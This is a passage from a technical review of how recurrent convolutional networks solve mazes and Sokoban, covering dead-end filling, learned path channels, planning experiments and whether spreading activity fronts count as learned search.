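A single 3×3 convolution can carry out this rule. Each open square begins with the value 1 and each wall with 0. In each round, the convolution adds the values of a square's four adjacent squares, four times the square's own value, and 2 if the square is the start or the goal. The square's new value is 1 if the total is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. A dead end has a total of 4 + 1 = 5 and fills, while a square in the middle of a corridor has 4 + 2 = 6 and stays open. Walls and filled squares have totals of at most 4, so they stay closed.

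Dead-end filling needs six non-zero weights. The flooding layer in Earle and colleagues' breadth-first automaton has 17, and the automaton needs further channels to extract the path. By this measure, dead-end filling is a simpler local rule than breadth-first search in a maze without loops.

The rule fails if the maze has a loop. Suppose that the wall below G becomes an open square:

```
 S  .  .  2  1
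 #  #  .  #  #
 .  .  .  .  G
 .  #  #  #  .
 .  .  .  .  .
```

The branch in the top row still fills, but every square around the lower loop now has at least two open neighbours, so none of them can fill, however long the rule runs. The output contains both the 6-move route and a 14-move detour around the loop.

The first evidence that a trained network uses this method came from its output. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the AI safety organisation FAR AI in 2023, describes a copy of Bansal's network retrained on 9×9 mazes and plots 40 iterations of its output on a 33×33 maze. In the author's interpretation, the network marks the start and goal as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both marks along the corridors. At a junction, the marks stop until all but one of the branches have filled. A positive mark then continues if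 any of the arriving marks is positive, and a negative mark continues otherwise.

The author was looking for a small example of a mesa-optimizer. He or she calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but considers its range of goals too narrow to teach much about more capable systems. The description is also an interpretation of the output on one maze, so it needed testing on many more.

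### How closely a trained network matches the rule

Knutson and colleagues compared dead-end filling with DT-Net, the network that Bansal and colleagues had trained, on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with different numbers of extra openings that create loops. The two outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including mazes where both were wrong in the same way.

The test can distinguish dead-end filling from breadth-first search only on mazes with loops, because every correct solver gives the same output on a maze without them. On a maze with loops, breadth-first search would return a shortest path, while dead-end filling would leave the loops in. DT-Net also left the loops in, and running it beyond 30 iterations did not change its output.

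Knutson and colleagues relate these failures to goal misgeneralization, where a trained system works competently towards a goal that matches the intended one only on its training data. Removing dead ends and finding the shortest path give the same answers in mazes without loops.

However, DT-Net does not fully match the textbook rule. In the training mazes, the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes without loops fell from 100% to 72%. The textbook rule would solve all of these mazes, since it never removes the start. Many of DT-Net's mistakes were on or right beside the start square. It seems to have learned a version of the rule that relies on the start having only one open neighbour.

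Matching outputs also don't show whether the network follows the same steps as textbook dead-end filling. In that algorithm, a filled square never changes again and a square on the route never changes at all, so one could hold each square fixed as soon as its answer is final and the rest of the maze would still come out right. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tried this with a released network from Bansal and colleagues, on 32 mazes of each size.

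They first ran the network normally and recorded the last iteration at which each pixel's answer changed. This averaged 6.2 on 9×9 mazes and 19.7 on 33×33 mazes. They then ran it again and froze each pixel's state at that iteration, or slightly later, while the other pixels kept updating. The table gives the number of mazes solved out of 32.

| When the state freezes | 9×9, after 30 iterations | 33×33, after 120 iterations |
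|---|---|---|
| Never | 32 | 19 |
| At the last change of the pixel's answer | 0 | 0 |
| 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| All pixels at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

On the 9×9 mazes, the answers were already correct when the states froze, because saving those answers outside the network and letting its states keep changing solved all 32 mazes. But the surrounding pixels still needed those states to keep changing for the next few iterations. Zhou and colleagues found a similar delay in looped transformers on another task.

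A maze counts as unsolved if even one pixel is wrong, so the zero in the table doesn't mean that the whole output collapsed. The final layers also combine neighbouring pixels, so a pixel's answer can change even when its own state is frozen. On 9×9 mazes, this happened to 2.9% of the pixels that were frozen at their last change. The test covers only one trained network, and the number of 33×33 mazes it solved was still rising when the run ended.

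DT-Net's later behaviour also differs from the textbook dead-end filling rule, whose state stops changing once it has finished. Bansal and colleagues had expected their network to settle too, but Knutson and colleagues found that its internal state usually kept alternating between two values. After more than 3,000 iterations, this happened on 79 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and 98 of 100 at 59×59. The alternation did not affect accuracy, because both values produced the same correct output.

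### Whether the architecture determines the procedure

Knutson and colleagues ran the same comparison on another network, PI-Net, and found low agreement with dead-end filling. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and were trained on the same 9×9 mazes. These results are only weak evidence that the two networks learned different procedures despite having similar local updates, and therefore that the architecture doesn't determine the algorithm.

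PI-Net's outputs usually looked much like those of dead-end filling. On large mazes or mazes with many loops, it often left the same squares open except for some missing segments. Outputs counted as agreeing only if every pixel matched, so a few missing pixels counted the same as a completely different answer. PI-Net may be following roughly the same procedure, but less accurately.

The networks also differ in how they run. PI-Net comes from Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. An equilibrium model looks for a state that its update would leave unchanged:

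```
state = update( state, maze )
```

DT-Net repeats its update. PI-Net instead uses Broyden's method, a general equation-solving procedure that estimates the next change to the state by comparing earlier attempts. This estimate uses the whole state, so one step of the solver can depend on distant parts of the maze even if the update itself is local. PI-Net is therefore not a clear example of repeated local computation.

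Changing the solver's settings greatly changed which mazes PI-Net could solve with the same trained weights. PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze with what appears to be the original limit on how much the solver retains from earlier attempts. Knutson and colleagues raised this limit from 40 to 1,000, and PI-Net then solved nearly all mazes up to about 59×59, though it did worse on larger ones.

Anil and colleagues also trained their network differently. They wanted path independence, meaning that the network reaches the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. They found that networks with more path independence did better on harder problems, and that training changes that increased it also improved performance. To train PI-Net, they started half of each batch from random states and half from zero, and varied the number of solver steps. Bansal's progressive loss also trains from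 varied states, but ones the network has reached itself.

Changing the training data for a single architecture gives better evidence. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes, some of which contained loops. Opening just 1% of the walls at random in the training mazes substantially raised overall test accuracy. Dead-end filling cannot remove loops that connect to the route, so the retrained networks must have done something else on at least some of these mazes. The architecture can evidently learn more than one procedure, and the training data affects which one it learns.

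Knutson and colleagues could not identify the new procedure. As they added more loops to the training data, the networks improved overall but transferred less well to larger mazes. The networks may combine partial methods that each work on some mazes, rather than follow a single algorithm.

IT-Net is a simpler equilibrium model based on DT-Net. When both were trained only on mazes without loops, DT-Net solved larger mazes perfectly, while IT-Net was better on mazes with loops. In two examples with loops, DT-Net left the loops in its answer, but IT-Net produced a single route. One of its routes was the shortest possible, and the other was three squares longer. IT-Net had 1.37 million weights and a different training method, so these results don't isolate the effect of the equilibrium design. But they show that networks with similar convolutions can generalize differently after training on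 the same kind of maze.

The architecture still narrows the range of algorithms a network can learn. Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data, and DT-Net's behaviour is consistent with this. A local rule with very few weights is enough to solve mazes without loops, and DT-Net learned something close to it. That rule no longer fits once the training data includes loops, so the same architecture has to learn a harder one.

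## The Sokoban network: what the architecture forces and what training added

Researchers inferred what the maze solvers do mainly from their outputs. In the Sokoban network, DRC(3,3), they have traced much of the planning to particular channels and kernels, so we can distinguish more precisely between what the architecture forces, what it favours and what the network learned in training.

### How the network stores and extends a plan

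An encoder with two 4×4 convolutions first turns the picture of the board into 32 channels. The three ConvLSTM layers also have 32 channels each and use 3×3 kernels. Every layer receives the encoded board at every tick, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. After the third tick, a small dense network maps the final state to a move.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a copy of this network on 900,000 levels for about two billion moves. The copy has 1.29 million weights. Guez and colleagues reported about two million for the same design, but confirmed privately that some of their published counts were misprints.

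In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of this copy and found that 59 of them hold the plan. They call these path channels. Many of them stand for one direction, and a strong value on a square means that when a box is there, the player will push it that way. Others do the same for the player's own steps. Here is part of a board on which the player will push the box B down twice and then right twice, onto the target T:

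```
  board          down channel     right channel
 B  .  .  .      1  0  0  0       0  0  0  0
 .  .  .  .      1  0  0  0       0  0  0  0
 .  .  T  .      0  0  0  0       1  1  0  0
```

The encoder starts short pieces of route beside the boxes, the player and the targets, and the kernels that connect the path channels lengthen these pieces. In a right channel, one kernel passes a value to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box, and another passes it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Weaker kernels pass values from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Obstacles produce negative values that stop a route or undo it. Where two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

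Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next by erasing what these channels had kept from earlier moves and letting the network recompute them. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3%.

### Evidence from a second network

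Bush and colleagues found plans of the same kind in a DRC(3,3) they had trained. One researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, worked on both projects, but the methods differed. Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict something from a weighted sum of a network's internal values. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which side. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used the 32 memory values that one layer stored for that square, and had only 160 weights.

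A probe can succeed by working out the answer itself, so the memory probes were compared with baseline probes trained on the visible board. The memory probes did far better, but this is weak evidence when the baseline gets only one square, because the contents of one square reveal little about where a box will go. Stronger evidence is that widening the input to 3×3 squares helped the baseline considerably but hardly helped the memory probes, so each square's memory already held the result of a computation over a larger area.

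A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To test whether the network uses what the probe detects, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The network normally takes the short route, so they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of that route and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after these edits and after edits of similar size from random probes.

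| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe (%) | Player's route, random probe (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The effects of the random edits varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the result for box routes in the first layer is the least certain.

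These were simple levels. On hard ones, Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 changed a box's next direction to the intended one in 49.3% of attempts. Counting a success in any of the three alternative directions raised the figure to 82.5%. In the later analysis, editing the path channels directly, without a probe, gave 86.3%. Edits to the player's route worked less often, in 53.2% of cases, partly because that route has no influence while the player is pushing a box.

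### One square per convolution

The architecture limits how far information can spread before each move. Three layers running for three ticks apply nine convolutions, which can carry information at most nine squares. The encoder extends this reach, because together with the first recurrent convolution it covers a 9×9 block of the board, or about four squares in each direction.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this limit is one reason the network has several channels for the same direction, although the limit doesn't require them. If only one layer had a channel for pushes to the right, a route could grow by only one square per tick. With such channels in all three layers, it can grow by one square in each layer, or three per tick.

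How close the plans come to the limit is less certain. On a 20×20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw routes extend 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target, which they say happened in "the first four steps". Four moves contain 36 convolutions, so the routes would have covered about a fifth to a quarter of the distance allowed. But they label the plot of these routes as the first tick of the second move, the fourth tick overall. By then the network has performed only 12 convolutions. Together with the encoder's head start, these allow about 15 squares. If "steps" was a mistake for "ticks", the routes grew at roughly half to two thirds of the maximum speed.

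On standard levels the propagation limit stops mattering almost at once. The outer ring of a 10×10 board is always wall, so no two playable squares are more than 7 rows or columns apart. The encoder has already spread information part of the way, so it can cross that distance in about four convolutions, before the second tick ends. But when Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 ticks and 45 convolutions, the decoded plans kept getting closer to what the player eventually did. The propagation limit cannot explain this continued improvement, so the extra time must go into what the trained weights do, such as following a route around walls, retracting it and choosing another.

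The network also learned to gain time for planning by making unnecessary moves. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five moves of a level, although every move reduces the reward. The decoded plans were worse than usual when these circles began and improved faster than usual while they lasted. Making the network wait for six moves at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of waiting moves, the player followed the same course afterwards for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels.

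They also trained new copies that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These copies stood still more often as the penalty fell, while the total number of steps spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. Most circles seem to serve as thinking time, though a few may be accidents. In levels that the network solved only after extra waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early without the extra waiting.

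### What the pooled shortcut can carry

The DRC's shortcut sends averages and maxima to the whole board, but it does not replace the slow spreading of plans. Each layer combines its 32 averages and 32 maxima into only 32 numbers and copies the same numbers to every square. These numbers can show that some box has a planned push to the right, but not where that box is.

A network could partly work around this. If a channel held the player's row number on the player's square and 0 everywhere else, its maximum would broadcast the row. The network could broadcast a few coordinates this way, but a route has a direction for each of many squares, and 32 numbers per layer leave little room for several routes at once.

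Taufeeque and colleagues found that the shortcut transmits the next move, which is information that needs no location. Four channels, one for each direction, mark this move on the player's own square. The shortcut takes the maximum of each channel and spreads it over the whole board in four further channels, which the dense network at the end uses to select the move. Editing the first four channels changed the move as intended in 98.9% of cases, and editing the other four did so in 99.7%. The route that leads to the decision still grows from square to square. The shortcut may have other uses, since 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained, but these uses can hardly be essential, because the network of Guez and colleagues learned to solve just as many levels without the shortcut.

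### One rule for every square

Convolution forces the network to apply the same kernels everywhere, but it doesn't force those kernels to extend routes. With random weights, they would scatter values in all directions. The limit on distance doesn't require the network to plan by extending routes either, because after the first few convolutions any square could in principle hold enough information about the board for the network to compute a route using only the information there.

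The architecture makes route extension easier to learn. Pushing a box to the right has the same effect in every part of the board, so a kernel that learns to move a value one square to the right in one corner works everywhere. Reusing the kernel at each tick extends a single push into a long route. A network with separate weights for every square would have to learn the same push again for each square. The architecture therefore favours extending routes by one shared rule, although sharing the rule would help little in a game whose moves differed from place to place.

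Convolution shares weights across positions but not across directions, so the network has to learn the rule for pushing a box left separately from the rule for pushing it right. The learned rules for the four directions are similar but not identical. Taufeeque and colleagues counted three channels for pushing boxes up, six for down, five for left and six for right.

The individual kernels are also less regular than the description suggests. The clear pattern, with large weights in the direction of travel and small ones elsewhere, appears when Taufeeque and colleagues average many kernels. Of the single kernels they plot for one direction, many show this pattern but most do not. They describe most of the others as shifted versions of it or versions with a square or two added. Some channels also store the whole map one or two squares out of place, so the researchers have to shift them back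 before the routes line up with the board. Local connections allow this because the network can handle a fixed shift with very little extra work.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found the same features. An automatic method that labelled channels by how well they predicted later moves found 21 to 28 channels for box movements in each new network and 31 in the original. These counts are approximate because the automatic labels agree only moderately with the manual ones. All five networks had kernels that extend routes in both directions, and most showed a clear pattern of competition between directions.

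The agreement among the five networks makes it unlikely that the mechanism is an accident of one training run. But all five had the same architecture and were trained on the same game with the same method, so we can't tell which of the three is responsible.

### Walls, failed routes and competing directions

An extension kernel alone would extend a route through a wall or past the target. Taufeeque and colleagues computed the extension kernels' contribution separately and found that it spills over onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark the targets cancel this spillover by adding negative values at the same squares. Nothing in the ConvLSTM architecture makes a route stop at a wall or a target, so the network must have learned this from the game.

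The negative values also let the network give up a route that it has already built. Because each path channel has kernels working in both directions, a negative value at the end of a route can travel back along it. In the sketch below, a plus sign marks a planned push to the right and a minus sign a negative value:

```
 +  .  .  .  #     a route starts at the box
 +  +  +  +  #     it grows as far as the wall
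 +  +  -  -  #     a negative value spreads back
 -  -  -  -  #     another direction can take over
```

In one 20×20 level, the route growing backward from the target reached a point where it could go straight or turn. It went straight because the kernels for straight extension have larger weights than those for turns. It then hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values spread back from the second wall to the point where the route could have turned earlier, and the route grew along the other branch until it met the piece growing from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network did not retract the route and planned to push the box through the wall.

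Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on transitions from 512 levels, choosing cases where a planned square had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. When they made the neighbour positive, the planned square kept its strength in 85.1% of cases in channels for pushes in the distant future, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding pushes that would trap a box. The test therefore strongly supports their account of backtracking for long-range plans, but that account explains only about half of the selected cases for the next few moves.

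The architecture gives the network a map-like memory with only one place for each square, but two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. In training, the network learned to keep the two pushes in separate channels. A short-term channel holds the earlier push, and a long-term channel, which covers roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, holds the later one. Once the player has made the first push, the second moves into the short-term channel.

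The short-term channels compete with one another. A strong value for "down" on a square strengthens itself and weakens "right", "left" and "up" on the same square, until one direction remains. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other starting right. The network usually settled on one of them within the first few moves. When they removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

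They could also date the appearance of this competition, because they had saved copies of the network throughout training. For each copy they averaged the weights that connect each direction to itself and those that connect it to other directions, and combined the two:

```
score = (self − cross) / ( |self| + |cross| )
```

A score of 1 means that each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others, and −1 means the opposite. For the first 10 million moves of training, both averages were close to zero and the score was near −1. By 19 million moves, under 1% of the roughly 2 billion in the full training run, the score had reached 1. The weights kept growing afterwards, but the pattern stayed the same.

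Competition is therefore learned, in that it is absent before training and appears with it. But an architecture could push its weights towards competition in any game, so this doesn't show that a different task would have produced something else. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man, which has no boxes to push, but that doesn't show whether its kernels are the same as the Sokoban network's. The rules for stopping and retracting are easier to attribute to the task, because they depend on what counts as an obstacle in Sokoban.

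### Why the network prefers short routes

Each move subtracts 0.1 points from the player's score, so training rewards short solutions, but neither analysis found that the network tracks and compares the lengths of routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for values attached to separate plans and found none. In the later analysis, they report that the strength of a path channel does not fall as a route gets longer.

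In their explanation, routes race to connect a box with a target. Each grows by a limited number of squares per tick, and the first to make the connection gains strength and suppresses the rest. Suppose two routes, one of 7 squares and one of 13, grow inward from both ends by one square per tick at each end. The shorter one joins up after 4 ticks and the longer one after 7, so the shorter one wins although nothing has measured its length. Breadth-first search finds shortest paths for the same reason.

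Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the longer route a head start. They built a level with one box, one target and two routes of 7 and 13 squares, and wrote all but two squares of each route into the network's starting state. Both routes then reached the target, and the network chose the longer one. When they left out three squares of the longer route and two of the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

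In the first case, the two routes had equally far to go, so timing alone could not decide between them. The longer one won because it arrived with a stronger value, which Taufeeque and colleagues attribute to the kernels for straight extension. The network can therefore prefer a straighter route to a shorter one. Other ties depend on equally arbitrary details. In the level with two equally good routes, the network chose "down" over "right" because the connections that strengthen "down" were slightly larger.

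The experiment used a single level with a starting state that would not arise in normal play, but it can test whether the network compares route lengths or picks the first route it completes, which ordinary levels cannot. A network that compared lengths should have chosen the 7-square route both times. The preference for short routes therefore depends on both the architecture, which limits how fast plans spread, and training, which added the competition that favors the first complete route. If a network could complete any route in one step, both routes would be ready at the same time, and it would need another way to prefer the shorter one.

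### Failures on larger boards

The convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but the dense network that picks the move accepts only 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the last layer, and the modified network solved many levels that were larger or had more boxes than those in training. In a public collection of levels, it solved 221 of the 486 no larger than 10×10 and 64 of the 484 larger in both dimensions. The larger levels were also harder in other ways, so size alone doesn't explain the drop.

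A more controlled test used levels where the boxes must travel up and down a series of lanes. The route is easy to see, and adding lanes makes it longer. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, however long it waited before moving. If the only problem had been too little time for information to travel, waiting would have helped.

The later analysis found that the cause was a weakening signal. On a 40×40 level, the values in the path channels faded as the route grew, and the route could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 90% of the value it received, for example, about 21% would be left after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Such losses would rarely matter on a 10×10 board, so there was little pressure during training to remove them.

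Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the recurrent kernels by 1.2 without further training. In the example, each square would now pass on 108%, so the value would no longer fade. The network solved the levels with lanes up to 25×25. It also solved larger versions of the level from the backtracking example, up to 40×40; before the change, it had failed at 30×30. Scaling all the weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, worked less well.

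Strengthening the kernels also strengthens the network's mistakes. With a factor of 1.4, the network got stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level and failed to backtrack, while its values elsewhere changed chaotically from move to move. The paper is inconsistent here, because its main text says that a factor of 1.4 stabilizes longer paths. Either way, the repair shows that the network had learned the right kind of rule for larger boards, with weights tuned to the size of the training levels. The maze network of Bansal and colleagues, which was trained to make progress from many different states, generalized much further beyond its training size.

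### Networks with fewer layers or no recurrence

Comparisons with other convolutional networks help show how much depends on recurrence. DRC(1,1) has a single ConvLSTM layer and one tick per move. The ResNet has no memory between moves and consists of nine blocks of three convolutions, each convolution with its own weights. Taufeeque and colleagues trained all three networks for the same number of moves. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, with and without six extra waiting moves at the start.

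| Network | Easy levels | Medium levels | Hard levels | Medium levels, after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 99.3 | 76.6 | 42.8 | 81.3 |
| ResNet | 97.9 | 59.4 | 26.2 | not possible |
| DRC(1,1) | 89.4 | 28.1 | 7.8 | 33.9 |

DRC(1,1) applies only one recurrent convolution per move, so the limit on distance affects it most. At its first move, information can travel about four squares in each direction, except through the pooled shortcut. After the network waits six moves, information can reach any playable square from any other, but the network still solves only 33.9% of the medium levels. Limited reach can therefore explain only a small part of its disadvantage. It also has about 300,000 fewer weights than DRC(3,3) and makes a third as many passes through each layer.

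Guez and colleagues compared three networks that have the same reach because each makes nine recurrent convolutions per move: DRC(3,3), one with nine layers and one tick, and one with one layer and nine ticks. The single-layer network did worse than DRC(3,3). The nine-layer network learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but reached about the same score on easy levels. After training on medium levels, it did slightly better, solving 94% against 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Reusing weights across ticks evidently helps a network learn quickly, but isn't necessary if the network has enough layers.

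Removing recurrence altogether slows learning further. After 20 million moves of training, the DRC of Guez and colleagues solved 80% of easy levels, a plain convolutional network 25% and a ResNet 14%. After a billion moves, the DRC solved 99%, the convolutional network 92% and the ResNet 96%.

The ResNet also contains a plan. A probe that read all of its layers predicted box movements with a score of 84.5%, close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), although Taufeeque and colleagues tested the two on levels of different difficulty. The ResNet builds this plan afresh for every move, and the plan improves through its early layers but not from one move to the next. So a network can lay out a plan over the board and refine it in stages without reusing its weights over time. We don't know whether the ResNet's layers also extend routes one square at a time, because the probes show only what each layer contains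 and nobody in these studies traced its kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues do not claim to have fully explained DRC(3,3) either. The network sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to another and then comes back to the first, and they don't explain what determines when it switches. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason. They caution that all their results come from one architecture and one game, and that a transformer, a convolutional ResNet or an LSTM without a spatial memory may learn a different algorithm.

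## Whether a spreading front is evidence of learned search

The Sokoban network extends routes square by square, but it can also abandon a failed route and settle on one of several alternatives. Whether this counts as search depends on how search is defined, and research on the network's internals uses two definitions.

### Two definitions

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) is another version of their paper on path channels. It lists four components that every search algorithm needs: a representation of states, a model of where each move leads, a rule for what to expand next, and a value for choosing between the plans it finds. The table applies this list to three procedures. A* is a standard search method that always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance so far and estimated distance to go. The flood marks every square that a player could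 reach from a starting square.

| Component | A* | Flood | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Squares reached so far | Marked squares | Planned pushes and steps on each square |
| Model of moves | Legal moves from each square | Spread to open neighbours | Kernels that extend routes, and signals that stop them |
| What to expand next | Lowest estimated total | Every open neighbour | Straight on before turning |
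| Choice of plan | Shortest route | None | Strongest route |

The flood works like the fill tool in a drawing program. It reaches squares in the same order as breadth-first search, so the two look identical to anyone watching only the moving edge. Unlike the flood, breadth-first search records how it reached each square, so it can recover a route afterwards. The flood has simple versions of the first three components, but it never forms plans, so it can't choose between them.

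Bush and colleagues define planning rather than search. They say a network plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning required an explicit model of the environment. A model-free network lacks one by design, so Bush and colleagues require only that the network predict consequences by some means.

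A front of plain marks meets none of these conditions. If the marks stand for actions, such as "push the box right from here", they can form a plan and meet the first condition. To show that the plan influences action, researchers have to change the plan and watch what the player does, as both Sokoban teams did. The remaining condition, evaluation, is the hardest to establish.

Guez and colleagues preferred to test behaviour, and asked whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should be said not to plan just because of how it does the imitating. The objection is fair, but a behavioural test can't reveal what a spreading front does.

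### Does the Sokoban network evaluate its plans?

Bush and colleagues designed levels to look for evaluation. In one level, the plan at the first tick sent a box down a corridor towards the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the player could not have got behind it to push it round the corner or reached another box further on. Over the following ticks, the network replaced the plan with a longer route. In another level, for three ticks the network planned to push two boxes to the same target. One of the boxes could not reach any other target, and the network redirected the other box over the next two ticks. When the researchers blocked an obvious route with a wall during play, the network formed a new route around the wall.

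These examples are consistent with the network evaluating plans, but they don't show how it detects a bad one. It might compute what the push would do, or it might have learned that a box at the entrance to a corridor usually causes problems. Either would produce the same change of route.

Levels without a player provide equally ambiguous evidence. The network still drew routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues think this suggests a search that aims to connect boxes with targets, but it also suggests that the network can form a route without first checking that a player could carry it out. In some of these levels the plan later disappeared, and the researchers could not explain why.

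They also saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could decode its plans and how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved when it had to wait five moves before acting. The two measures were strongly correlated. This supports a link between the decoded plans and the use of extra time, although both might rise because the network was getting better at the game.

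The network's states also differ from those of a textbook Sokoban search, which treats each arrangement of the boxes and the player as a separate state. On a level with 30 open squares and four boxes, the boxes can be placed in 27,405 ways and the player on any of the 26 remaining squares, which makes about 710,000 states. Taufeeque and colleagues found no single state in the network that combines the boxes and the player. The network handles each box separately, so it has to resolve conflicts between boxes by changing their routes, as in the example with the shared target.

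Researchers only partly understand the network's rule for what to expand next. Routes tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain this bias. They also suspect that some channels they could not label act as learned heuristics that strengthen or weaken particular routes on difficult levels.

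On the evidence so far, the network forms plans, acts on them, and usually improves them when it revises them. It has something like each of the four components of search, but it never represents the whole position that a sequence of pushes would produce.

### Fronts that carry no plan

Local rules also spread information in networks trained on tasks without any moves. In *Image Segmentation via Cellular Automata*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2020) trained a neural cellular automaton to produce segmentation masks, which mark the part of an image that each pixel belongs to. Each pixel has a cell that takes the pixel's colour as an input, and a large random subset of the cells updates in each round. Gradient descent trains the cells' shared rule from the final masks. The smallest version has fewer than 10,000 weights, yet its masks are consistent across the whole image. For this to happen,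 evidence about what each pixel belongs to has to spread from cell to cell.

*Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020) gave the cells a task that requires agreement. Each cell sits on one pixel of a handwritten digit and must classify the whole digit by exchanging information with its neighbours. A cell in the middle of a vertical stroke can't distinguish a 1 from a 4 without information from elsewhere in the digit. Each cell keeps a score for each of the ten digits, and its output is the digit with the highest score. The cells usually converge on the right digit.

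Only cells on the ink update, so evidence spreads along the stroke and round its bends, much as a front in a maze follows a corridor. The cells were also trained to handle one digit changing into another, which requires a new answer to replace the old one across the digit. On a screen, this replacement looks much like a network changing its plan.

In *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time*, Jacobs, Budzinski and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional recurrent networks on segmentation tasks where the correct label for a pixel depends on distant parts of the image. The networks learned to produce waves that travel across their internal state and carry information about shape and surroundings. To label a pixel, the system uses all the values the waves produce there over time, not just the last one. The researchers compare this to a drum, whose shape affects the frequencies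 at which it vibrates. The networks clearly outperformed feed-forward networks with only local connections. With fewer weights, they also rivalled U-Nets, which gather information from the whole image by shrinking it and enlarging it again.

None of these systems represents an action or a future state, so a learned front that crosses the whole image is not enough to show search. Even in a maze, a front can remove dead ends without comparing two routes. Search doesn't need a front either, since depth-first search follows a single route until it fails and then goes back to the last junction.

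The digit automaton also shows why competition alone is weak evidence of learned search. Its ten scores compete on each cell until one leads, much as four directions compete on each square in the Sokoban network. The important difference is that the automaton's scores classify an existing image, whereas a path channel represents a push that the player may make 20 moves later.

### What an untrained network would show

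A network with random weights would be a useful baseline, because training could not have caused any front it produced. The main experiments on the Sokoban network don't include this measurement. Bush and colleagues used random probes to edit plans, but only in a trained network. Taufeeque and colleagues examined copies of the network saved early in training, but they measured the weights that produce competition, not how activity spread. The maze studies compared trained networks with one another.

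To run the experiment, a researcher would give an untrained network two boards that differ only in the target's position, and after each convolution record the squares where the two internal states differ. The edge of that region is the front. The boards should contain long detours, so that a front that ignores walls arrives much earlier than one that follows the corridors. In the DRC, the researcher should first remove the shortcut that pools information over the whole board, because it would spread any difference to every square within a tick or two.

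The size of the random weights would matter, because the difference would fade within a few squares if each square passed on only a small part of what it received, and would grow out of control if each passed on too much. The experiment would therefore need many networks with weights of several sizes. The researcher would then repeat it on trained networks, also without the shortcut. The table lists some possible results.

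| With random weights | After training | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Front ignores walls | Front ignores walls at the same speed | The architecture accounts for the front |
| Front ignores walls | Front follows corridors | Training taught the network about walls |
| Front fades after a few squares | Front crosses the board | Training taught the network to sustain the front |
| Front follows corridors | Front follows corridors | Following corridors needs no training |

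The last result would be surprising, because random kernels add a wall's input to the sum like any other input. A wall would therefore change a signal without blocking it.

Even a clear effect of training would not establish that the network had learned to search, since training also taught the digit automaton to spread evidence along a stroke. It could help to train the same architecture on the same boards to do a second task that needs no plan, such as marking every square the player can reach. If that network's front also followed the corridors, the same behaviour in the Sokoban network would be evidence that it had learned about walls, but not that it had learned to plan.

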